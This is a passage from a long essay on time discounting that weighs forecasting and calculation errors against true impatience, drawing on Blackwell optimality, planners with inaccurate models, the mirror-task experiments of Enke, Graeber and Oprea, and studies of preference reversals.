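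In general the inferred weight is D + (1 − D)µ/u, so when µ and u have the same sign, a bigger outcome seems more heavily discounted. Halevy's students instead discounted the smaller outcome more, asking for proportionally more to wait for $10 than for $100. People may think harder when more is at stake, as Gershman and Bhui found in experiments that Gabaix and Laibson cite. If so, α changes with the size of the reward, and no single α describes a person's choices.

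### Experience, time to think and commitment

Forecasting improves with practice, but there is no obvious reason for pure time preference to change with it. Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict less discounting from people who know a domain well, have time to think or are free of distractions. They cite a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer as if they discounted by 10 per cent a second, a rate at which a reward loses nearly 90 per cent of its weight in twenty seconds. In a task with the same timing that resembled foraging, the same monkeys hardly discounted at all.

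Some of the human evidence fits too. Bisin and Hyndman found that procrastination declines with experience of a task, and several experimenters found that people discount more when they have to keep something else in mind. Experience also seemed to matter in the study of childbirth. If forecasting ability varies across domains, measured discounts should also be only weakly related across them. Researchers have found this repeatedly, including at Berkeley, where the correlation between discounts for work and for money was near zero.

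Much of this evidence has other explanations. People with higher scores on intelligence tests choose more patiently, but they may also have more savings and cheaper credit. A distracted person may forecast next month less accurately, or may care less about it for the moment. Gabaix and Laibson also report that Liebman and Luttmer raised the share of older workers employed a year later by four percentage points by explaining how much their pensions would grow if they retired later. But a true discounter who had underestimated those payments would also have changed plans on hearing the correct figures.

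The two explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about commitment. A hyperbolic discounter who comes to understand himself should start to want commitment, like the paper's 50-year-old who finally deletes the chess app from his iPad. Someone whose only trouble is poor forecasting should discount less with experience and still have no use for commitment. Pure commitment is rare in markets, as we would expect if people were of this second kind. The Berkeley experiment is harder to reconcile with the model because the people who chose to bind themselves were the more present-biased ones, which forecasting error doesn't explain. Gabaix and Laibson expect forecasting error to operate alongside ordinary discounting and present bias.

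### Discounts that change no choices

An agent can also discount in practice without giving up anything it values. For example, if it can have 1 now or 2 after five steps, it chooses the 2 as long as 2δ⁵ > 1, where δ is the discount factor for one step. Any δ above 0.871 therefore leads to the same choice as no discounting. The table shows the lowest factor at which the agent still chooses the later reward for other delays and for a smaller advantage.

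| Later benefit, against 1 now | After 5 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 | 0.986 | 0.9986 |
| 1.1 | 0.981 | 0.9981 | 0.99981 |

Blackwell (1962) proved a general result of this kind in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*. Every day an agent observes which of finitely many states it is in and picks one of finitely many actions. It then receives a benefit and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Blackwell showed that a single policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each state, is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. This result also gives a meaning to planning without a discount when the future has no end and the undiscounted totals are infinite.

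Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise why this is true. The discounted value of a policy is one polynomial in δ divided by another. Two policies can therefore be equally good at only finitely many discount factors, unless they are equally good at all of them. There are only finitely many policies, so their ranking changes at only finitely many discount factors below 1 and stays the same between the last of these and 1.

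Below that point the ranking may change several times. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent can take 1 today or choose a course that brings 6 tomorrow and −8 the day after, which we can think of as a party and then a hangover. The second course is worth 6δ − 8δ², which is more than 1 only when δ is between 0.25 and 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.2 turns down the party because it is too far off, and one with a δ of 0.9 turns it down because of the hangover. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the agent's choice away from the undiscounted one. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two courses can switch any number of times as δ rises. Someone who discounts less, but still discounts, may therefore for a while move further from her considered values.

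We also can't name one discount that is small enough for every problem. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes problems, constructed by earlier researchers, with n states in which the gap between 1 and the required discount factor shrinks roughly as 1/2^(n/3). With 60 states, the gap is about one part in a million. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), a few awkward states can be enough to require such a small discount, even if a much heavier one would work in all the others.

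Blackwell's theorem also requires a finite number of states. In Tannira and Bettencourt's example of a reward that grows by a fixed amount each period, the best time to collect is period 20 with a discount of 5 per cent, period 100 with 1 per cent, and period 1,000 with 0.1 per cent. No policy is best for all small discounts. With no discount, f(0, U) ranks every later date above every earlier one, so no date is best and the planner never has a reason to stop waiting.

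### A heavier discount as a remedy for a poor model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner with an inaccurate model of the world may do better by its own standard if it discounts the future more heavily than its values call for. A planner with a perfect model would gain only quicker calculation from doing this.

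Their planner has seen each action a limited number of times in each state, and it uses those observations to estimate the probabilities of what will follow. It then finds the policy that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. It may plan with a lower discount factor than the one we use to judge the result. With a factor of zero, it considers only immediate rewards, so if it knows those, errors in the estimated probabilities don't affect its choice. As the factor rises, more policies could be best under some set of probabilities, so there are more bad policies that chance patterns in the observations could lead it to choose. In a problem with ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. With a factor of zero and no ties, only one of them can be best, but with a factor close enough to 1, at least 256 can, unless the highest reward is available in every state.

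Jiang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the planner's loss, the value it gives up compared with the best policy. Let H = 1/(1 − δ) be the planning horizon, which is the sum of all the planner's weights, and let H* be the horizon of the discount factor by which we judge it. With probability at least 1 − q, and for rewards between 0 and R,

loss ≤ R(H* − H) + 2RH² × √( log(2SAP/q) / 2n )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of policies that could be best at that δ, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first part is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as H grows. The second is the cost of trusting the estimates, and it grows with the square of H but shrinks as the observations accumulate.

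The table shows the H that minimizes this limit when there are ten states and two actions, H* is 100, q is 0.05, and P is 1,024, its largest possible value. Losses are in units of R, and the worst possible loss is 100.

| Observations of each action in each state | Best horizon H | Best δ | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30.3 | 0.97 | 85 |

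The upper bounds on the loss are so close to the worst possible loss that they guarantee very little. But the discount factor that minimizes them rises towards the true one as the planner learns, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether the factor that minimizes the actual loss does too.

They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged every plan with a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem the planner received between 5 and 50 records of ten random steps. With 50 records, it had seen each action about 25 times in each state. The loss was usually lowest when the planner used an intermediate factor. The best factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. At 0.65, a reward ten steps away has just over 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 90 per cent at the true factor of 0.99.

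No single discount factor was best for all amounts of data, but the planner could use its data to choose a good one. It divided its observations into three parts, made plans from two of them with various discount factors, and tested the plans on the third. The resulting losses were close to those of the best fixed factor for each amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also finds that intermediate factors work best and that the best factor rises as the model improves. In *POMRL* (2022), relying more on accurate prior knowledge has the same effect as having more data.

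Random problems make heavy discounting look fairly harmless, though. In these problems, every action leads at random to one of five states, so the planner's first action has little effect on where it is a few steps later. Many human decisions are structured differently. A degree, for example, takes years of work and brings its reward only at the end, but a planner with a discount factor of 0.65 would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 five steps later.

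Heavy discounting also hurts a planner that must gather information before it can act well. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that puts extra value on information with one that plans for reward alone, on two tasks that require several observations. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 points higher on the other. With factors of 0.9 and 0.95, its advantage disappeared because the benefit of the later observations was too far in the future to matter. So a planner that discounts heavily because its model is poor also has less reason to improve the model.

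The extra discount helps only because this planner treats its estimates as certain. A planner that considered every way the world might be, weighted each by its probability, and chose the policy with the best average result could not expect to gain from it. Gabaix and Laibson's agent handles her uncertainty this way, and an extra discount on top of her forecasts would make her choices worse.

### A chess program that takes the pawn

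A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead may win a pawn and so lose a game it could have won. Its goal is to win, and a win on move 50 is worth as much as a win on move 15, so it does not discount the future. It may seem to, because nothing beyond its search affects its choice. A faster computer lets it look further and avoid the mistake.

A program with perfect foresight and a discount on winning would make different mistakes. Suppose it can either win for certain in 20 moves or take a line that wins in two moves nine times out of ten and otherwise loses. It prefers the certain win if δ²⁰ > 0.9δ², which means δ must be above about 0.994. With a lower discount factor, it gambles. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about reaching goals in general. An agent with a factor close enough to 1 picks the shortest of the routes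 most likely to succeed, but with a lower factor it may give up some chance of success for speed. However, no discount on winning would make a program with perfect foresight give up a certain win for a pawn, because a pawn is worth nothing in itself.

The short-sighted program does this because it can't search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions it can reach, for example by counting pieces. The score stands in for the chance of winning, but it is a different utility function. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) proposes changing the utility function as a remedy. The planner keeps its short horizon but learns new rewards, designed so that pursuing them in the near future also maximises the original total. People use similar stand-ins. A student who cares about understanding a subject may work for marks because they arrive sooner. If she then chooses the easier of two courses that run in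 the same term, discounting the value of understanding doesn't explain her choice.

A planner that can search only a limited number of futures may do better with a short horizon, even when it knows the rules perfectly. Jiang and colleagues tested a program that had an accurate simulator but a limited number of trials. With 5,000 trials it did best with a fairly shallow search, and the best depth increased as the number of trials rose to 100,000.

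### When one function is enough

For Gabaix and Laibson's agent, the hypothesis is true if µ is zero and the error in her forecasts depends only on delay. The second condition is hard to meet, because some distant events are easy to imagine and some near ones are not. Suppose she can take one of two holidays, both ten months away, and µ is zero for both. A trip to a country she has never visited would be worth 12, and a stay at a cottage she knows well would be worth 8. If α is 0.1 a month for the new country and 0.01 for the cottage, her forecasts average 6 for the new country and 7.3 for the cottage, so she usually goes to the cottage. Because the delay is the same for both, any discount for delay would leave the new country ahead.

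An observer could describe her choices well by fitting a separate α for each kind of benefit. To find her considered values, the observer would have to remove all these discounts, and would also need to know that they came from forecasting error, because a true discounter with the same curve would make the same choices. The true discounter might stand by her discount when she thought about it, whereas the forecaster would say that she had wanted the better holiday all along.

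The planner with a poor model uses one set of rewards but discounts more heavily than its considered values do, so the hypothesis can be true of it as well. Those values need not have a discount of exactly zero, because in a finite problem a small enough discount leads to the same choices as none. However, the heavier discount must change with the planner's knowledge, so a single x will not cover both its familiar and its unfamiliar decisions. To infer the discount from choices, an observer also has to know what the planner believes. If the planner passes up the 2 because it wrongly thinks the route is blocked, an observer who knows the route is open will infer a factor below 0.871, whatever discount the planner used.

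## Testing whether hyperbolic discounting is a calculation error

Someone who can't forecast next year's benefits precisely may choose as if she discounted them. But even someone who knows exactly what she will receive, and when, can misjudge what it is worth to her now, because it is hard to combine an amount with a delay. Suppose each month of delay takes 4 per cent off the value of a payment. Then $50 in seven years is worth $1.62 today, and most people would probably guess too high.

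In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether errors of this kind produce the hyperbolic curve. Most explanations of the curve concern what people want or expect, such as a special attachment to the present or distrust of the payer. If miscalculation produces it instead, the curve should also appear in problems that need the same reasoning but involve no delay.

### Payments that shrink

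In the *mirror* task, a payment of between $40 and $52 "shrinks" a stated number of times, keeping 96 per cent of its value each time, and the participant receives what is left immediately. So "$50 shrunk 12 times" means $30.64. The participant chooses between the shrunken payment and each amount on a list that rises in steps of $2, and the point where she switches shows what she thinks the payment is worth. In the matching delay task, she uses the same kind of list to value $50 received in 12 months.

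Unlike the delay task, the mirror has a correct answer. Participants had a one-in-five chance of a bonus that could depend on one of their mirror choices. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore value a payment shrunk n times at 0.96ⁿ of its stated amount, whatever she thinks about the future. These weights are exponential, and participants whose answers follow any other curve lose money.

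Five hundred people did 18 problems of each kind, with delays of up to seven years. The delayed payments were hypothetical, and Enke and colleagues told participants to assume that the money would certainly arrive. To keep one task from influencing the other, they based their main comparison on the task each person did first. The delay task came first for 254 people and the mirror for 246.

Both groups produced the hyperbolic curve. In the mirror task, people undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. If we count each shrinking as a month and convert the answers to annual discount rates, the correct rate is always 39 per cent. The participants' rates started well above that and fell by about 5 percentage points for every further twelve shrinkings. With real delays, the rate fell by 5.6 to 5.8 points a year. The text and tables of the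 2024 draft give slightly different figures, but in both, the fall in the mirror task was nearly nine-tenths as steep as the fall with real delays.

Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror answers gives a δ of 0.96 a month, which is the true factor, and a β of 0.85. In an experiment with delays, economists would normally read that β as present bias, and experiments on tedious work have produced similar values. Here it can only reflect mistakes, and it describes them badly, because many valuations were too high and a β below 1 can only lower them. When Enke and colleagues fitted the formula to each person separately, β was below 1 for 61 per cent.

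People who gave low values in one task tended to give low values in the other. The correlation across matching problems was 0.34, about as high as the correlation between people's answers to the same delay questions several months apart. If everyone had solved the mirrors correctly, their answers would not have varied and so could not have correlated with the delay answers. Still, a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the delay answers, and real differences in how people weight the future could explain much of the rest.

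For some periods, people faced problems covering the whole period and problems covering each half. Suppose a woman would exchange $100 in a year for $80 in six months, and any amount in six months for 80 per cent as much now. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she should exchange the $100 in a year for $64 now. This holds for every discount function, because D(12)/D(0) equals D(6)/D(0) times D(12)/D(6). But people discounted the whole period less than the two halves together, by 7.6 points a year with delays and 9.9 points in the mirror. So they seem to respond too little to the length of a period, whether it is made up of months or shrinkings.

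### Doubt and difficulty

A second experiment gave 645 people delay problems with hypothetical money. After each list, they said how certain they were, as a percentage, that their true valuation lay in the $2 range where they had switched. Enke and colleagues call the shortfall from 100 per cent *cognitive uncertainty*. They used a check question to make sure that participants understood this as doubt about their own valuation, not about the payment. Everyone also answered two of the lists twice. People expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and changed their answer on 60 per cent of the repeated lists.

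Another 500 people made similar choices about food-delivery vouchers, with a one-in-four chance of receiving one. Each voucher was valid for only seven days from its starting date, so people could not save it for later as they could cash or an ordinary gift certificate. The table shows the quasi-hyperbolic estimates.

| Decisions | β | δ per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, nothing delayed | 0.85 | 0.960 |
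| Money, no doubt | 0.87 | 0.973 |
| Money, some doubt | 0.72 | 0.980 |
| Vouchers, no doubt | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| Vouchers, some doubt | 0.85 | 0.941 |
| Money, complicated descriptions | 0.72 | 0.989 |

When Enke and colleagues estimated β from each person's choices about money, people with more doubt and less consistent answers still had a lower β, so the pattern is not just an effect of averaging different people's curves.

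They describe people who are confident in their choices as nearly exponential discounters. That description fits the results for vouchers better than those for money. Between delays of one month and seven years, the annual discount rate for money fell by a factor of 4.5 when people expressed doubt and by a factor of 2 when they expressed none. Decisions that were both free of doubt and consistent came closer to exponential discounting, with the discount rate declining only a tenth as steeply as in the other decisions. Some of that consistency may be superficial, though. A person who always waits for the later payment, perhaps to avoid having to think, gives the same answer every time and has a constant discount rate of about zero.

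Doubt need not be a sign of error, either. Someone who discounts hyperbolically and calculates correctly may still feel unsure, because she badly wants a treat this weekend and also wants more money later.

To test whether difficulty itself changes the curve, Enke and colleagues gave 302 other people the same kind of problem in a more complicated form. About half saw the amounts written as arithmetic, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and the rest saw the delays written that way. Average doubt was 35 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the earlier group, and the annual rate fell with delay about 28 per cent faster. Writing $40 as arithmetic should not make anyone care less about next year, so this is good evidence that error affects the shape of the curve. However, these participants also had only 25 seconds for each list, and time pressure alone could have had the same effect.

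### How easily people overlook delay

Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, had already shown that haste can do this. They described people's weights with the function

D(t) = exp(−(at)^b)

where a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to delay. If b is 1, discounting is exponential. If b is below 1, the weights fall too quickly at first and too slowly later. At a delay of 1/a the weight is 0.37 whatever the value of b, so that delay marks the boundary between the near and the far future.

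This function describes the errors in the mirror task well. Shrinking by 4 per cent corresponds to an a of 0.0408 and a b of 1, which puts the boundary between 24 and 25 shrinkings. The table shows how a person with the same a but a b of 0.5 would value $50.

| Times shrunk | Correct value | Value if b = 0.5 | Annual discount rate if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $40.85 | 91% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $24.83 | 50% |
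| 24 | $18.77 | $18.58 | 39% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $7.85 | 23% |

Ebert and Prelec changed b in four experiments. In the first, 309 people said what amount today would be as good as an $80 prize at a later date. Some considered one delay and others five, from a day to a year. In the second, 100 students rated restaurant certificates, either in one minute or with as much time as they liked. The other two experiments, with 121 and 218 students, used gift certificates for an online store. In one, Ebert and Prelec told some students to make sure the arrival date affected their ratings consistently. In the other, they showed some students each delay as a row of slashes, one for every two weeks.

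| Less attention to delay | b | More attention to delay | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delay | 0.35 | All five delays | 0.57 |
| One minute | 0.27 | Unlimited time | 0.60 |
| No instruction | 0.23 | Told to treat dates consistently | 0.43 |
| Delay in words | 0.44 | Delay as slashes | 0.57 |

Impatience, as measured by a, did not change significantly in the last three experiments. When Ebert and Prelec applied the same instruction or the same slashes to the certificates' face value, how much people cared about money did not change either. People seem to consider money without prompting, but to take full account of delay only when something draws their attention to it.

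These results count against the discounting hypothesis. If careful thought moved people towards f(0, U), they should give later benefits more weight at every delay. In all four experiments, the people who attended more to delay gave more weight to the near future but less to the far future. They moved towards an exponential discount rather than towards no discount. This does not refute the hypothesis, because a few minutes' attention is much less than the reflection that would give someone's considered values. But it does mean that people can make fewer errors without discounting less.

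### Moving both payments back

Insensitivity to delay distorts comparisons between short and long periods. It should matter much less in tests of stationarity, which add the same delay to both payments. A person who misjudges the length of six months probably makes the same mistake both times.

Enke and colleagues included such tests. With real delays, the annual discount rate was 4.2 points lower when both payments were further away, as present bias would predict. In the mirror, it was 3.8 points higher. The effect with delays was no stronger among people with more doubt or when the descriptions were complicated. They conclude that designs of this kind still measure present bias properly. If the mirror's opposite effect also operates with real delays, present bias may be somewhat larger than the 4.2-point difference.

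The difference between the two discount rates is still far smaller than the curve implies. In the delay task, the fitted β was 0.77 and the fitted δ was 0.98 a month. Someone with those weights would discount at about 52 per cent a year over the first six months and about 20 per cent a year over the next six. These rates differ by more than 30 percentage points, so most of what the fitted β captures must be something other than present bias.

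The experiments on tedious work are less exposed to this problem, because they compare choices made in advance with choices made on the day about the same two work dates. Enke and colleagues think difficulty may affect such choices too, but their experiments do not test this.

### The dispute over mirrors

Oprea first used mirrors to study risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea 2024), a lottery consists of 100 boxes. For example, ten might contain $25 each and the rest nothing. The participant receives the contents of one box picked at random. In the mirror of this lottery, she receives the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. On average, people overvalued mirrors like this one and undervalued mirrors in which most of the boxes contained money, much as they did with the lotteries. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky 1979) describes this pattern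 in choices about risk. Oprea argued that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. They found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 per cent, the median valuation of a mirror was correct, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of all participants valued some prospect above a strictly better one, for example 10 per cent of $25 above 90 per cent of $25. About 3 per cent did so in earlier studies of lotteries.

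Some participants may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random. Random answers average near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50, so carelessness alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Wu, one of the critics, avoided this problem in a new experiment by asking people to choose between two options, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10 per cent chance of $25. Random answers would split evenly between the two. People in this experiment treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

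Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and the error rate fell by more than half over the questions about how mirrors pay. Only 10 per cent of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as if they concerned lotteries. Participants who made more errors in training also departed further from expected value in the lotteries, and confusing mirrors with lotteries would not explain this.

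He also shows that among participants with no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, as do about 75 per cent of individual mistakes. He argues that the critics' result depends on using the median. But a few random answers would distort the average. If valuations range from $0 to $25, nine-tenths of the possible answers are too high for a mirror worth $2.50, and three-quarters are too high for one worth $6.25. Random answers to the fourfold tasks would therefore err in the predicted direction between 75 and 90 per cent of the time.

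Oprea's other main finding is that people who make these errors with mirrors also make them with lotteries, even among participants with no training errors. People who answer carelessly in both tasks would also produce this correlation. Oprea would count such answers as a response to complexity, since people often avoid difficult calculations by not trying very hard, while his critics call them measurement error. The two sides still disagree about whether the same thing happens outside a confusing experiment.

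Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make these errors even when there is no risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought the pattern irrational and traced it to general features of perception. People still overweight small chances even if complexity causes them to do so. Wakker adds that economists can use prospect theory to remove such distortions from people's choices and find out what they really want. By the same reasoning, people may really choose hyperbolically even if they do so because they respond too little to delay.

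### How far the objection applies to time

The critics' first explanation, that participants mistook the mirrors for real choices between delayed payments, is less plausible for *Complexity and Time*. The main comparison uses the first task each person did. People who started with the mirrors did not know that they would later choose between delayed payments, so they could hardly have carried over an attitude to waiting from those choices.

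Their second explanation does apply to the time study, which also used lists and reported averages. A random answer on a list that ends at $50 will usually be too low for a payment worth $48 and too high for one worth $1.62. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth switches at a random point. Their average valuation will be 87 per cent of the stated amount after one shrinking, 59 per cent after twelve and 13 per cent after 84, where the correct figures are 96, 61 and 3. The implied annual rates are 82, 41 and 26 per cent. This clearly hyperbolic pattern comes entirely from the one person in five who answers at random.

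Random answers probably don't explain the whole pattern. In the mirror task, the discount rate fell by 5.7 points for every twelve shrinkings when people gave different answers to a repeated list, and by 2.6 points when they gave the same answer twice. People who answer at random seldom give exactly the same answer twice, so the 2.6-point fall suggests that people really do respond too little to the number of shrinkings. However, always switching near the middle of the list would have the same effect.

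Plain choices like Wu's would be a better test. If most people chose $44 over $50 shrunk once to $48, random answers could not explain it.

Whether participants used a poor shortcut or hardly tried, lists like these can turn an exponential weight on delay into a hyperbolic curve. The dispute over which they did therefore matters less for the shape of the curve than for everyday life, where people seldom choose from lists but often have to decide quickly. Errors in arithmetic cannot be the only cause of such curves, because Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons switched between rewards in the same way when they saw only two coloured keys and had no figures to calculate from.

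### A noisy reading of one function

To the extent that the curve is an error, the discounting hypothesis is wrong to treat everyday approximations as a second function, f(x, U). Someone who misjudges delays still has only her original weights, but her choices reflect them inaccurately, making her look too impatient about next month and too patient about the distant future. The error also varies with how the question is posed. Similar students had a b of 0.27 with a minute to decide and 0.60 with unlimited time, so an observer who estimated x from choices would get different values depending on how long people had to decide.

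Setting the fitted discount to zero would therefore remove too much. Suppose a woman accepts $41 now in place of $50 in a month, and also values $50 shrunk once at $41. The shrunken payment is worth $48, so she probably values the delayed one at about $48 too, and has given too low a figure both times. If she accepts $8 now in place of $50 in seven years, and values $50 shrunk 84 times at $8, she probably values the distant payment at less than $2. Correcting her delay answers with her mirror answers in this way would give a discount of about 4 per cent a month. The correction assumes that she makes the same errors in both tasks, and a correlation of 0.34 suggests that this is only partly true.

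Discounting also appears to persist in the more confident decisions. Where people expressed no doubt, the fitted δ implies a discount of 28 per cent a year for money and 42 per cent for vouchers, on top of any present bias. As with Halevy's students, part of this may reflect a shortage of cash or, for the vouchers, a wish for dinner this week. But being confident in a valuation means being confident that it matches what one wants now. A person can be quite sure she would rather have the voucher today and still decide, after thinking about why, that the delay should not have mattered so much.

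## Inconsistent choices that no discount rate explains

People also contradict themselves within a single hour, about options that come no closer in that time. Psychologists call this preference reversal too, but here the ranking depends on how the experimenter asks. Suppose a safer bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while a riskier bet offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are nearly equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Many people would rather play the safer bet, but if they owned both, they would ask more money to sell the riskier one. Below, a *pricing reversal* means choosing one option while putting a higher price on the other.

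### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, first asked 173 male students to choose between the bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet in a pair, 127 of the 173 asked a higher price for the riskier one. In a second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In a third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third time.

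| Experiment | People | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices that could have led to that kind of reversal. If carelessness alone had caused the reversals, the percentages in the two columns should have been much closer. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

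The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. In their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, a larger gap between the two prizes made more people price the riskier bet above the safer one but had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected choices but not prices. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports pricing reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino as well.

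In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott described experiments they had designed to discredit the preference reversal results as applied to economics. The reversals persisted even when students could win real money. Grether and Plott concluded that, taken at face value, the data suggest that people do not optimise anything even in the simplest choices.

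That is a stronger conclusion than the data require. Someone could have a stable ranking of the bets, reveal it when choosing between them, and misreport it when naming a price. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that choices associated with reversals took longer than others. They attribute this to imprecise preferences combined with overpricing.

### The same reversal with delayed payments

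In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked for pricing reversals in choices over time. One question offered a hypothetical choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People also stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. Fifty-seven per cent chose the $1,600, and the reversal rate for this pair was 49 per cent.

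No discount function can produce this pattern. Suppose a woman has any discount function D and any utility function U that rises with the amount. Her price for the $1,600 is the immediate payment C that she finds equally good, so U(C) = D(1.5) × U(1,600). If she chooses the $1,600 over the $2,500, then D(1.5) × U(1,600) is greater than D(5) × U(2,500), so she must also put a higher price on the $1,600. Hyperbolic discounting can't produce the pattern either, because she gives both answers on the same day and applies the same weights to both.

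To find out whether the choices or the prices were at fault, Tversky and colleagues also asked people to choose between each delayed payment and a fixed amount of cash. Suppose the woman prices the $1,600 at $1,000 and the $2,500 at $1,500, and the fixed amount is $1,250. If she takes the cash over the $2,500, she has overpriced the $2,500. If she takes the $1,600 over the cash, she has underpriced the $1,600. If she does neither, her choices are circular, because she prefers the $1,600 to the $2,500, the $2,500 to the cash, and the cash to the $1,600. Tversky and colleagues attributed about 55 per cent of the reversals to overpricing the later payment alone and only 15 per cent to circular choices.

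The discounting hypothesis could still hold under that diagnosis, since an observer could ignore stated prices and estimate the discount from choices. But Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, point out that the diagnostic method could classify a reversal only when the fixed amount happened to lie between a person's two prices, as it did in 104 of 296 reversals. The method also could not detect that someone had overpriced both payments.

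Li and Loomes repeated the question in pounds with 116 people, asking everything four times. They also had people choose between each delayed payment and cash amounts from £400 to £1,400, which gave a second estimate of each payment's value. Their main analysis covers 102 people, of whom 70 chose the £1,600 over the £2,500 at least three times out of four. Of these 70, 47 valued the £2,500 more highly when they named values directly, and 38 did when Li and Loomes inferred the values from the choices against cash. Only one or two people reversed in the other direction. Li and Loomes conclude that circular choices are much more common than Tversky and colleagues thought.

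I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A person who answered the cash questions at random would appear to value both payments at £900, the middle of the range, and the averages were in fact about £900. Careless answers therefore hide any difference between the two payments. Ignoring differences of £25 or less, 29 of the 70 people valued the £2,500 more and 30 valued the £1,600 more. We would expect roughly this split if most of them barely distinguished the two payments when comparing them with cash.

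If some people's choices really are circular, they are a bigger problem for the hypothesis than hyperbolic weights are. A re-applied hyperbolic formula always gives a ranking, even though the ranking differs from day to day, while circular choices fit no ranking at all. To exploit someone whose preferences reverse over time, a competitor has to wait for her valuations to change, as Ainslie describes in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, but he could exploit someone with circular preferences without waiting.

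The estimated discount also depends heavily on whether people are asked to name a value or to choose. From the values people named, Li and Loomes infer an average discount of 10.8 per cent a year for the £2,500. From the same people's choices against cash, they infer 22.9 per cent. For the £1,600, the two figures are 18.2 and 49.1 per cent. Li and Loomes leave open which method, if either, comes closer to what people want.

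### Effects that a different U could absorb

Other inconsistencies arise within choices between dated payments. Some of them disappear if we change U, but U also determines the person's considered values.

People discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. In *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten and Read give the example of someone who is indifferent between $100 in one month and $150 in four months, but prefers $1,500 in four months to $1,000 in one. The delays are the same in both choices, so the discount function cannot explain the difference. Scholten and Read call this pattern probably the most robust anomaly in choices over time, although researchers have not found it in animals.

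If well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, U makes the pattern harder to explain. For someone who otherwise spends $1,000 a month, an extra $100 adds 68 per cent as much well-being as an extra $150, while an extra $1,000 adds 76 per cent as much as an extra $1,500. She should therefore seem more impatient about the larger sums. Loewenstein and Prelec proposed in 1992 that people value each gain separately, rather than adding it to their other spending, and that U($1,500) is a larger multiple of U($1,000) than U($150) is of U($100).

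One such function, U(x) = x + 10√x, removes the anomaly. It gives $100 a value of 200, $150 a value of 272, $1,000 a value of 1,316 and $1,500 a value of 1,887. If the extra three months reduce a payment's weight to 0.734, the later $150 is worth 200, so she is indifferent between it and the earlier $100. The later $1,500 is worth 1,385, more than the 1,316 for the earlier $1,000, so she waits for it.

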